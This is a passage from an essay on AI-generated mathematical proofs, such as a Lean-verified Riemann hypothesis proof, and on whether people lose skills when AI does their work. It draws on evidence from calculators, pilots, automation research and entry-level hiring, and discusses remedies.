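The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed the Riemann proof within a day. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent programs then confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, which rules out changing a definition to make the theorem trivial. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept an invalid proof.

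This is more checking than almost any human proof has had, but it doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. According to Williams, the code is probably longer than all the Lean people have ever written. Reading Alpöge's abandoned written version at 20 pages a day would take 34 years.

The proof still depended on human understanding. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. In November 2026, expert guidance still seemed to help a lot on the hardest problems and much less on many others.

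### Understanding as the aim

The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' real job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do it. In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede use this idea to separate logical proofs, which are chains of valid steps that a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. People rarely had to distinguish the two, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding something about why the theorem was true.

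Thurston's career shows why logical proof may not be enough. In the early 1970s he proved a series of remarkable theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject because they had heard he was finishing it off. He thought there was plenty left to do, but his papers hadn't conveyed his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing his ideas, and many people joined him. Critics then complained that he had published some of those ideas without complete proofs, which shows that making ideas intelligible isn't enough either.

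Tao (2026) worried about something similar five days before OpenAI's announcement. He didn't think Navier–Stokes mattered much for its physical applications, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work. He thought the problem was valuable because solving it could lead to further progress. A solution produced mainly by AI might "contaminate" the problem by giving away the answer without the ideas.

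Gamburd describes the history of machine proofs as a staircase. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. People devised the strategy, and the computer did work that was tedious but not deep. Haken later said the computer could print the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, but nobody would want to see it. In 2014 a computer verified every step of Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to stack spheres, and again a person could explain the plan. Gamburd thinks the important change comes when no human understands why a theorem is true, however much of the work the machine did.

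In September he expected truly unreadable proofs "before too long", and the Riemann proof appeared about two months later. For now it is very close to what he described, though it may become readable later.

The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, whose 2022 reflections Gamburd discusses, cared only about how theorem-proving machines would affect people. He compared mathematics beyond human comprehension to a tree falling in an empty forest. He also thought that machines and concepts "compete for a similar function". A good concept lets someone grasp in one step what would otherwise take pages of calculation. If a machine can do all the calculation, people have less need to invent concepts, and may miss some they would have liked.

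### Truth, whoever finds it

There is a good case for caring less about understanding. In 1901 Helge von Koch showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by more than a fixed multiple of √x × log x. Mathematicians have understood his argument for more than a century, but they couldn't prove the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof established it, and with it von Koch's result and those of many other papers that had assumed the hypothesis. Number theorists can rely on those results today even if nobody ever reads the 17 million lines of the proof.

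Knowing that a hypothesis is true can also save mathematicians effort. They won't spend years looking for a counterexample, and they can look for a simpler proof with much more confidence. It would therefore be a mistake to discard a result because its proof is ugly.

De Toffoli and Duede accept that a formal proof is an important contribution, but they deny that AI has really solved a problem when people can't understand the solution. This partly depends on how they use the word "solve". The Clay Institute lends their usage some support, writing on its Navier–Stokes page that a proof provides understanding as well as certainty. But however we define "solve", a proof nobody understands would still answer the question of a physicist who only wanted to know whether blow-up is possible, though it wouldn't satisfy a mathematician who wanted to understand why.

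The argument for valuing the answer itself is therefore strong for the Riemann hypothesis, because many other results depend on it, and weaker for Navier–Stokes. If Tao is right about the applications there, the answer matters less than what people might have learned while working toward it.

### Chess, Go and dance

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster published a statement about his and Alpöge's work on the problem. He wrote, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Romero went further after the Riemann proof and wrote that mathematicians were watching "a field die". But chess survived because people enjoy playing it, and perhaps mathematicians should keep doing mathematics for the same reason.

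De Toffoli and Duede agree with part of this. They cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's point that the aim of a game can differ from the purpose of playing it. People playing Twister try to win, but winning isn't why they play. But De Toffoli and Duede think treating mathematics as a game is an unnecessary retreat. Mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions, connect distant areas and teach, and this work doesn't end when a machine answers one question. That is true for now, but it doesn't show that machines will be bad at those things.

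Games offer some encouraging evidence about skill. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed millions of moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had barely changed for decades, then improved clearly after AlphaGo beat the best humans in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before. They seem to have learned from the programs even without explanations of the programs' moves.

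However, professional Go and chess players have to play serious games without a program, even if they have studied with one for months, so their income depends on what they can do unaided. Journals don't require mathematicians to prove their theorems without AI. Competition therefore pushes players to learn, but it will push mathematicians to delegate if that lets them publish more.

The mathematician Tarik Aougab prefers to compare mathematics to dance, as a human practice. People would have no reason to stop dancing if a machine could leap higher than any dancer, because they don't dance in order to leap high. Dance is a better comparison than chess in one respect, since people can enjoy dancing without anyone winning.

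Defining mathematics as a human activity avoids the question of whether mathematicians will still be needed. Under that definition, a machine could prove every open conjecture without doing any mathematics, but students deciding whether to spend six years on a doctorate would still want to know if anyone needed their results.

A better version of the claim, which doesn't depend on a definition, is that nobody can understand a theorem for someone else, any more than they can enjoy a dance for them. If it is good for a person to see why there are infinitely many primes, they can get that good only by thinking it through themselves, even if a machine taught them the proof. This gives people a reason to learn mathematics, but a weaker reason to discover it, since they could understand a machine's discovery just as well if someone explained it.

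### Could AI explain its own proofs?

If AI learns to explain its proofs well, much of the argument from understanding will become an argument for using it. Gamburd is pessimistic about this because proof checkers reward systems for correctness, not for readability. He is right about the incentive, but companies could change it by asking mathematicians to rate explanations, or by testing whether a student who reads one can then solve a related problem. The readable Euler proof also involved heavy AI assistance, which suggests that the trouble with the other papers isn't permanent. Buckmaster told NPR that his and Alpöge's earlier work was poorly written because OpenAI was hurrying to release an answer, which forced them to rush theirs.

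Tao has been trying to use AI to improve human understanding rather than replace it, which was the subject of a talk called "Math 2.0" that he mentions in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026). The post invites people to explore arguments against Siegel zeroes, which would be exceptions to a general form of the Riemann hypothesis. The day before, Tao had posted a sketch of a proof that there are none. Since the answer was already available, participants could use AI mainly to understand the subject better.

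Explanation may have limits, because some true statements might have only long proofs with no memorable idea, which even a brilliant teacher couldn't shorten. Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, observed in August that most of AI's successes so far were counterexamples, which it found by trying paths that people would have thought unpromising. According to Gamburd, Gowers proposed a higher standard, in which AI proves theorems by methods that are surprising at first but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". Mathematicians can't yet say whether the Riemann proof meets this standard, because they don't know its methods.

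Peter Sarnak of Princeton suggested a different test after his former student Jacob Tsimerman asked him what AI would have to do before he took it seriously. A system would have to decide whether a famous conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan is true, with no access to outside mathematics. Sarnak expects it to fail, because the known proof relies on theories that people built over decades. The Riemann proof doesn't contradict his prediction, since it also relied heavily on such theories. But his test is a poor guide to mathematicians' future, because no human could pass it either and AI systems will continue to have access to libraries.

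Suppose that by 2030 an AI system could explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a good graduate student in a month. Human understanding would have advanced a great deal, which would satisfy Thurston's aim. Many mathematicians would probably still feel they had lost something, because they wanted to find the idea themselves and not only be told it. That is a perfectly good thing to want, just as a climber may want to reach a summit without a helicopter, but it is harder to ask taxpayers to fund it.

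### Who would pay for human mathematics?

Universities and governments pay most research mathematicians, partly to teach and partly because their results might be useful. If AI supplies the results, the second reason becomes much weaker. Hardly anyone would pay to watch a mathematician prove a lemma, whereas a dance company can sell tickets. Chess players can also live on prizes, lessons, sponsors and online audiences, though only a few live well.

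It isn't clear that AI can currently prove theorems more cheaply than people can. If a mathematician costs $200,000 a year in salary and overheads, the $6–10 million of computing behind OpenAI's proof would pay for 30 to 50 years of work. But mathematicians had collectively spent much longer than that on the problem since Jean Leray's pioneering 1934 paper, and the next proof may cost far less to compute.

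Teaching is a safer source of funding. Societies will want people who can tell whether a formal statement means what its users think it means, and somebody has to train them. This could support many mathematics departments, but they might look more like classics departments, whose members study and pass on other people's great works. Classics departments do valuable work, but they are usually small.

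Money also affects whether people can work together. On 11 September, twenty-five Fields Medallists published a statement about what they called the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes work could have shown how well people and AI collaborate, but had become a "scrappy, messy battle". Buckmaster said that OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for its rival. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs in its own search. It later set up an advisory group on mathematics, and Martin Hairer, another signatory, joined. The group has no say over how fast OpenAI pursues new results.

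Gamburd fears that mathematicians will start to hide unfinished work so that a company with more computers can't finish it first. In the sixteenth century, Niccolò Tartaglia revealed his method for solving cubic equations only under an oath of secrecy. A return to such secrecy would harm human mathematics even if the funding survived, because people learn a lot from each other's half-formed ideas.

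### Skill among research mathematicians

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI erodes the skills of research mathematicians. Bastani studied school pupils, and Liu studied members of the public doing fractions, so we can't infer much from either about someone who has worked on prime numbers for 30 years. Such skills have also had very little time to fade. Mathematicians told NPR in September that AI had burst into their field only in the previous six months. In the simple model of practice from earlier, if a person handed four fifths of her work to AI for six months, her skill would fall from 100 to about 91. That drop would be hard to notice in a job where a good idea may come once a year.

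Checking other people's proofs may be the first skill to suffer. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. With AI able to help this quickly, it would be hard to persuade a busy referee to spend months looking for gaps by hand. But looking for gaps teaches people how arguments fail, much as fixing errors taught the programmers in the Trio experiment how the library worked.

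Beginners risk never acquiring the skill at all, which is called never-skilling. A doctoral student usually starts with a problem that is new but not too hard, and many of OpenAI's 377 results in October were presumably about that difficult. Students can still work on problems that AI could solve, just as pupils still practise fractions. But they may not be able to publish the solutions, and it takes unusual patience to spend a year on a problem when AI could quickly provide the answer. Liu's results on giving up are weak, but they suggest that we can't assume students will have this patience.

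A useful study could give mathematicians a flawed proof from their own field each year and ask them to find the gap without AI. It would need to begin soon, while enough people still do most of their mathematics by hand to provide a comparison.

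## Does it matter if practised skills fade?

A sceptic might ask why it would matter if mathematicians became worse at finding gaps in proofs, as long as a machine could find them. Hardly anyone now can use a slide rule, shoe a horse or work out a square root by hand, and few people mind. Keeping a skill also takes time. The medical students who kept up their surgical knots practised for half an hour every two weeks, or 13 hours a year. Someone who maintained ten skills at that rate would need more than three working weeks a year, and might do better to learn something new.

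The worry is also old. Margondai and colleagues point out that Plato condemned writing for similar reasons, and few people think literacy made humanity less intelligent. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. People whose minds are already failing may stop using computers, so this doesn't show that technology protects anyone. But the finding gives little support to the fear that relying on tools causes general mental decline.

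### What happened with calculators

People who defend letting skills go often cite calculators, and the research mostly supports them. *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 reports on school pupils of all ages. When schools used calculators alongside ordinary teaching, the average pupil got better at mathematics with pencil and paper in every grade except the fourth. In fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten, sustained use seemed to damage basic skills. One bad result in 13 grades could be chance. But pupils learn long multiplication and division at about that age, so the calculator may have replaced practice they needed then.

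*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 later studies. Pupils in all grades who had used calculators in lessons were better at solving problems on tests without them. Their routine calculation either improved, as it did for weaker pupils, or stayed about the same. But Ellington found too little data to say reliably whether pupils retained their skills, and even less on whether the skills transferred to other work. So there is good evidence that calculators needn't stop children learning arithmetic, but almost none on whether adults later forget it.

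AI also takes over parts of the work that a calculator leaves to the pupil. Suppose a school is sending 12 classes of 28 pupils on a trip in coaches that seat 52. A pupil with a calculator has to decide to multiply 12 by 28 and divide by 52, then realise that 6.46 means seven coaches. If the pupil gives the question to an AI system instead, it plans the calculation, does the arithmetic and judges the result, so the pupil practises almost nothing. The pupils in the calculator studies still did the planning and judging, and had ordinary lessons too, so we can't learn much from their results about a tool that does everything.

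### The ironies of automation

One reason to keep a skill is that somebody has to supervise the machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is harder than it sounds. In the industrial plants Bainbridge described, designers automated the work because they thought human operators were unreliable, but left the operators whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. This usually meant watching the system and taking over when it failed.

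Operators who only watch a plant run get out of practice. When they have to take over, something unusual is probably happening, so they need more skill than average even though their own has declined. They also lack the detailed knowledge of the plant's current state that people build up by controlling it. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get this knowledge.

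Watching is difficult too. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by hand, which later operators wouldn't have. In a modern example, Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun by directing Claude with what he had learned from writing the first version himself.

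Airline pilots have had this problem for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still steer and read their instruments fairly well, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer and its map, six flew the wrong heading after an abandoned landing, three descended below the minimum height, and only one avoided every error on the researchers' list. When the researchers gave them a faulty altimeter and disabled the warning, 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

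Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots before they got used to automation, so some pilots may never have been very skilled. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. That could mean pilots keep the skill by following what the computer is doing, but inattentive pilots would make more mistakes even if they had lost no skill.

Manual control can fade as well. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

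Even if pilots' manual skills fade, passengers are better off overall if automation prevents more accidents than the loss of skill causes. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, says that automation has made flying substantially safer, though using it continuously doesn't maintain manual skill.

### When machines check better than people

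If machines are better than people at checking work, perhaps people shouldn't supervise them at all. Bainbridge saw part of this problem when she pointed out that engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task".

Margondai and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older AI systems. When the person was better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone. In a later experiment, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

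By late 2026, machines could check some work that was far beyond any human referee, such as the Riemann proof, and AI quickly helped people find problems in the human-written proof that Ravi Vakil posted. For work like this, it makes little sense to keep people in practice just to repeat the machine's checks.

But a machine checks work against a standard, and somebody has to decide whether that standard is right. The Lean check of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof couldn't show whether the theorem was the one the prize was meant to reward. During the Bun rewrite, Sumner had to notice that Claude's empty placeholders weren't what he wanted. AI systems will probably get better at this too, but until they do, supervisors need to know enough about the work to recognise when a result passes the check but isn't what was needed.

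An employer can test how well its supervisors review work by planting known errors and measuring how many they catch, as Margondai and colleagues suggest. If they catch hardly any, the employer should either train them properly or stop treating their approval as a safeguard.

### Who trains the seniors?

Supervisors have to learn the work they oversee, and until recently they usually learned it by doing the routine parts as juniors. AI can make it unprofitable for any one firm to train juniors, even if all the firms will need supervisors later.

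Suppose a junior takes three years to train and costs a firm 60 a year in pay and teaching time. For the next five years, her work is worth 40 a year more than her salary to whichever firm employs her, or 200 in total. Half of juniors leave for another firm as soon as they finish training. Before AI, a junior's routine work was worth 55 a year, but now that AI does most of it, her work is worth only 20.

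| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of three years' pay and teaching | 180 | 180 |
| Value of her work in those years | 165 | 60 |
| Net cost of training her | 15 | 120 |
| Total gain to all firms | 185 | 80 |
| Expected gain to the firm that trains her | 85 | −20 |

With AI, the firms together still gain 80 from each junior they train. But the firm that trains her expects to lose 20, so it would rather wait and hire a junior another firm has trained. If every firm does this, there will be no trained juniors to hire. In this example, the junior could solve the problem by accepting about 7 a year less in pay while she trains, as apprentices have traditionally done, though that favours people whose parents can help with the rent. And if AI can also do the seniors' work by the time she finishes, firms will have been better off not training juniors.

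Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes a related loss in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM. AI lets senior engineers work faster, but it can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with experts. A senior engineer who can have AI do a task has less reason to give it to a junior and talk her through it.

Data on entry-level hiring fit this account, though they don't prove it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed American payroll records up to September 2025 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by a relative 16%, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The falls were mostly in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it. Lee (2026) reports in *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가* that an August 2026 update put the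 gap at 19%.

Lee also reports Bank of Korea figures showing that South Korea lost 285,000 jobs held by young people between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 94% of the loss, but they gained 173,000 jobs for people in their fifties. A general slump would not easily explain that difference, but South Korea also has fewer young people every year.

However, the New York Fed found that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT came out, according to Lee, so AI can't have caused the whole decline. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees.

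These findings can be reconciled. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, but she isn't learning to be a senior programmer either, so the payroll records are more relevant to the training problem than the unemployment figures. The payroll records can't yet show a shortage of seniors, because today's missing juniors wouldn't have become senior for some years.

### If the AI goes away

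A skill can also be a backup for when the tool stops working. For most office work, a short outage is only a nuisance, because the report can wait a few hours. An outage is more serious when the work can't stop. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator can sometimes make a failing plant safe by shutting it down, but nobody can shut down an aircraft in the air. Waiting also doesn't help when the tool is gone permanently, as it was for the accountants who forgot parts of their job while an automated system did it.

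Losing a skill can also weaken a firm's bargaining position. Suppose a firm pays 10 for AI work that its staff could do for 60. The supplier can't charge more than 60 for long, because above that price the staff would take the work back. If the staff forget how to do it, the supplier could charge anything up to what the work is worth to the firm, perhaps 200, until the firm retrains them or finds another supplier. Competition should normally keep the price well below that, and a firm can also run a downloaded model. But if only a few companies supply everyone, customers have fewer alternatives when one raises its price.

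A contract with a second AI supplier would often be cheaper than keeping a whole workforce in practice. It protects the firm against one company's outage or price rise, but not against a broken network or a fault that both systems share. To prepare for those, a firm with 100 accountants might keep five in practice to teach the others during a long failure. This wouldn't work for airlines, because every flight needs its own pilot who can take over if the automation fails.

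### Agreeing to what you can't assess

A tenant might ask an AI system whether a 40-page lease she doesn't understand is fair, and sign it after getting a yes. She will usually be legally bound by every clause, but in the ordinary sense she has agreed to rely on the AI, not to any clause she knows nothing about.

That can be reasonable. Patients consent to operations whose details they can't assess, and tenants signed leases they didn't understand long before AI. But a patient can usually find out about the surgeon's training and get a second opinion. To rely on an AI system in the same way, the tenant needs some idea of how often it is right and whose interests it serves. If she can't assess any of its answers about leases, she won't notice if the system gets worse or if the company behind it starts to favour landlords.

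Margondai and colleagues separate deciding what one wants from checking what one gets. They think the ability to check probably erodes without practice, but that people don't obviously lose the ability to decide what they want by delegating. The distinction is useful, but being unable to check can also change what a person wants. If the tenant wants a garden and the AI tells her that nobody at her income can get one, she may stop wanting it because she can't check whether the claim is true.

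People who know how to judge an answer can still be misled by a wrong one. In one experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they took to be an AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. These doctors had the skill to read mammograms, but they also needed the habit of forming their own view.

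Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University told Communications of the ACM that society would benefit from treating a few skills as "non-negotiable", such as checking a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. With such general skills, the tenant could find the clause about her deposit, read it slowly and see whether it matches what the AI told her, even though she isn't a lawyer.

### Four remedies

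No experiment seems to have compared the main remedies directly, and the evidence for each comes from a different kind of task.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Time it costs | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting the task first | People who worked longer on logic puzzles before asking for help improved more, but they chose how long to work | Minutes on every task | Learners who expect a test |
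| Asking for explanations | Students randomly allowed AI, most of whom asked it to explain things, scored higher a week later, though the gap was uncertain | Very little | Curious people who aren't in a hurry |
| Regular unaided practice | In a randomised trial, half an hour every two weeks preserved a surgical skill for six months | About 13 hours a year for that skill | Hobbyists, and professionals whose employers pay for the time |
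| Tools that withhold answers | A tutor that gave hints avoided the harm that an ordinary chatbot did to pupils' exam results, but brought no gain over having no AI | Longer than getting the answer | Teachers, on behalf of their pupils |

Unaided practice has the best evidence for people who already have a skill, since the other three rows are mostly about learning something new. What people practise also matters. In Casner's experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practised spotting instrument failures handled them no better than the other pilots, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar ones. Bainbridge recommended training operators in general strategies because nobody can simulate unforeseen faults.

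Getting people to practise is also hard. EASA encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand but doesn't require it. In Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), airline training managers said that many airlines discourage or ban manual practice on passenger flights. Pilots avoid it because monitoring software might flag small deviations, and the least experienced pilots practise least. If this happens in a profession where lives depend on the skill, an office worker with a deadline is unlikely to write every fifth report without AI.

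Attempting the task first is easier to arrange. In Work Shift, Richard Smith and Arafat Kabir recommend that workers reason on their own before consulting AI. They base this on a survey in which people with less confidence in AI reported thinking more critically, but that finding doesn't show that reasoning first preserves a skill. The Harvard experiment found that people tend to dislike being made to reason first.

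Tools that withhold answers have the same problem, because anyone who wants the answer can open a different tool. For now, they make most sense in schools, where somebody other than the user chooses the software. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) proposes AI feedback that makes users remember and reflect, and systems that encourage people to use them less. It also calls for public information campaigns and regulation, because AI companies have no apparent economic incentive to do either. Among about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, it found only ten on threats to cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling.

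### Which skills to keep

Safety is the strongest reason to keep a skill, but it applies to fairly few skills. One is navigating an aircraft without a map display. A pilot may never need to do it, but if she does, she will have no time to relearn it. Airlines should pay for the practice, and regulators should probably require it, since encouragement hasn't been enough.

Other skills are worth having because people use them to learn something else. A child who can do rough arithmetic in her head knows that 12 × 28 can't be 3,360, and she will need that sense of size when she gets to algebra. Finding errors in code may also help a new programmer learn other things. It matters much less if these skills get a little rusty once the person has learned what they led to.

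Some skills are worth keeping because the person who has them enjoys or values using them. A programmer who likes writing code by hand can do it at weekends without having to show that it makes her better at her job. Other people have little reason to insist that she keep it up or to talk her out of it.

People can drop many skills, such as formatting a bibliography in a journal's house style. Doing this teaches very little, and hardly anyone does it for fun. If the AI is down on the day the article is due, the editor can wait until the next day for the formatted bibliography.
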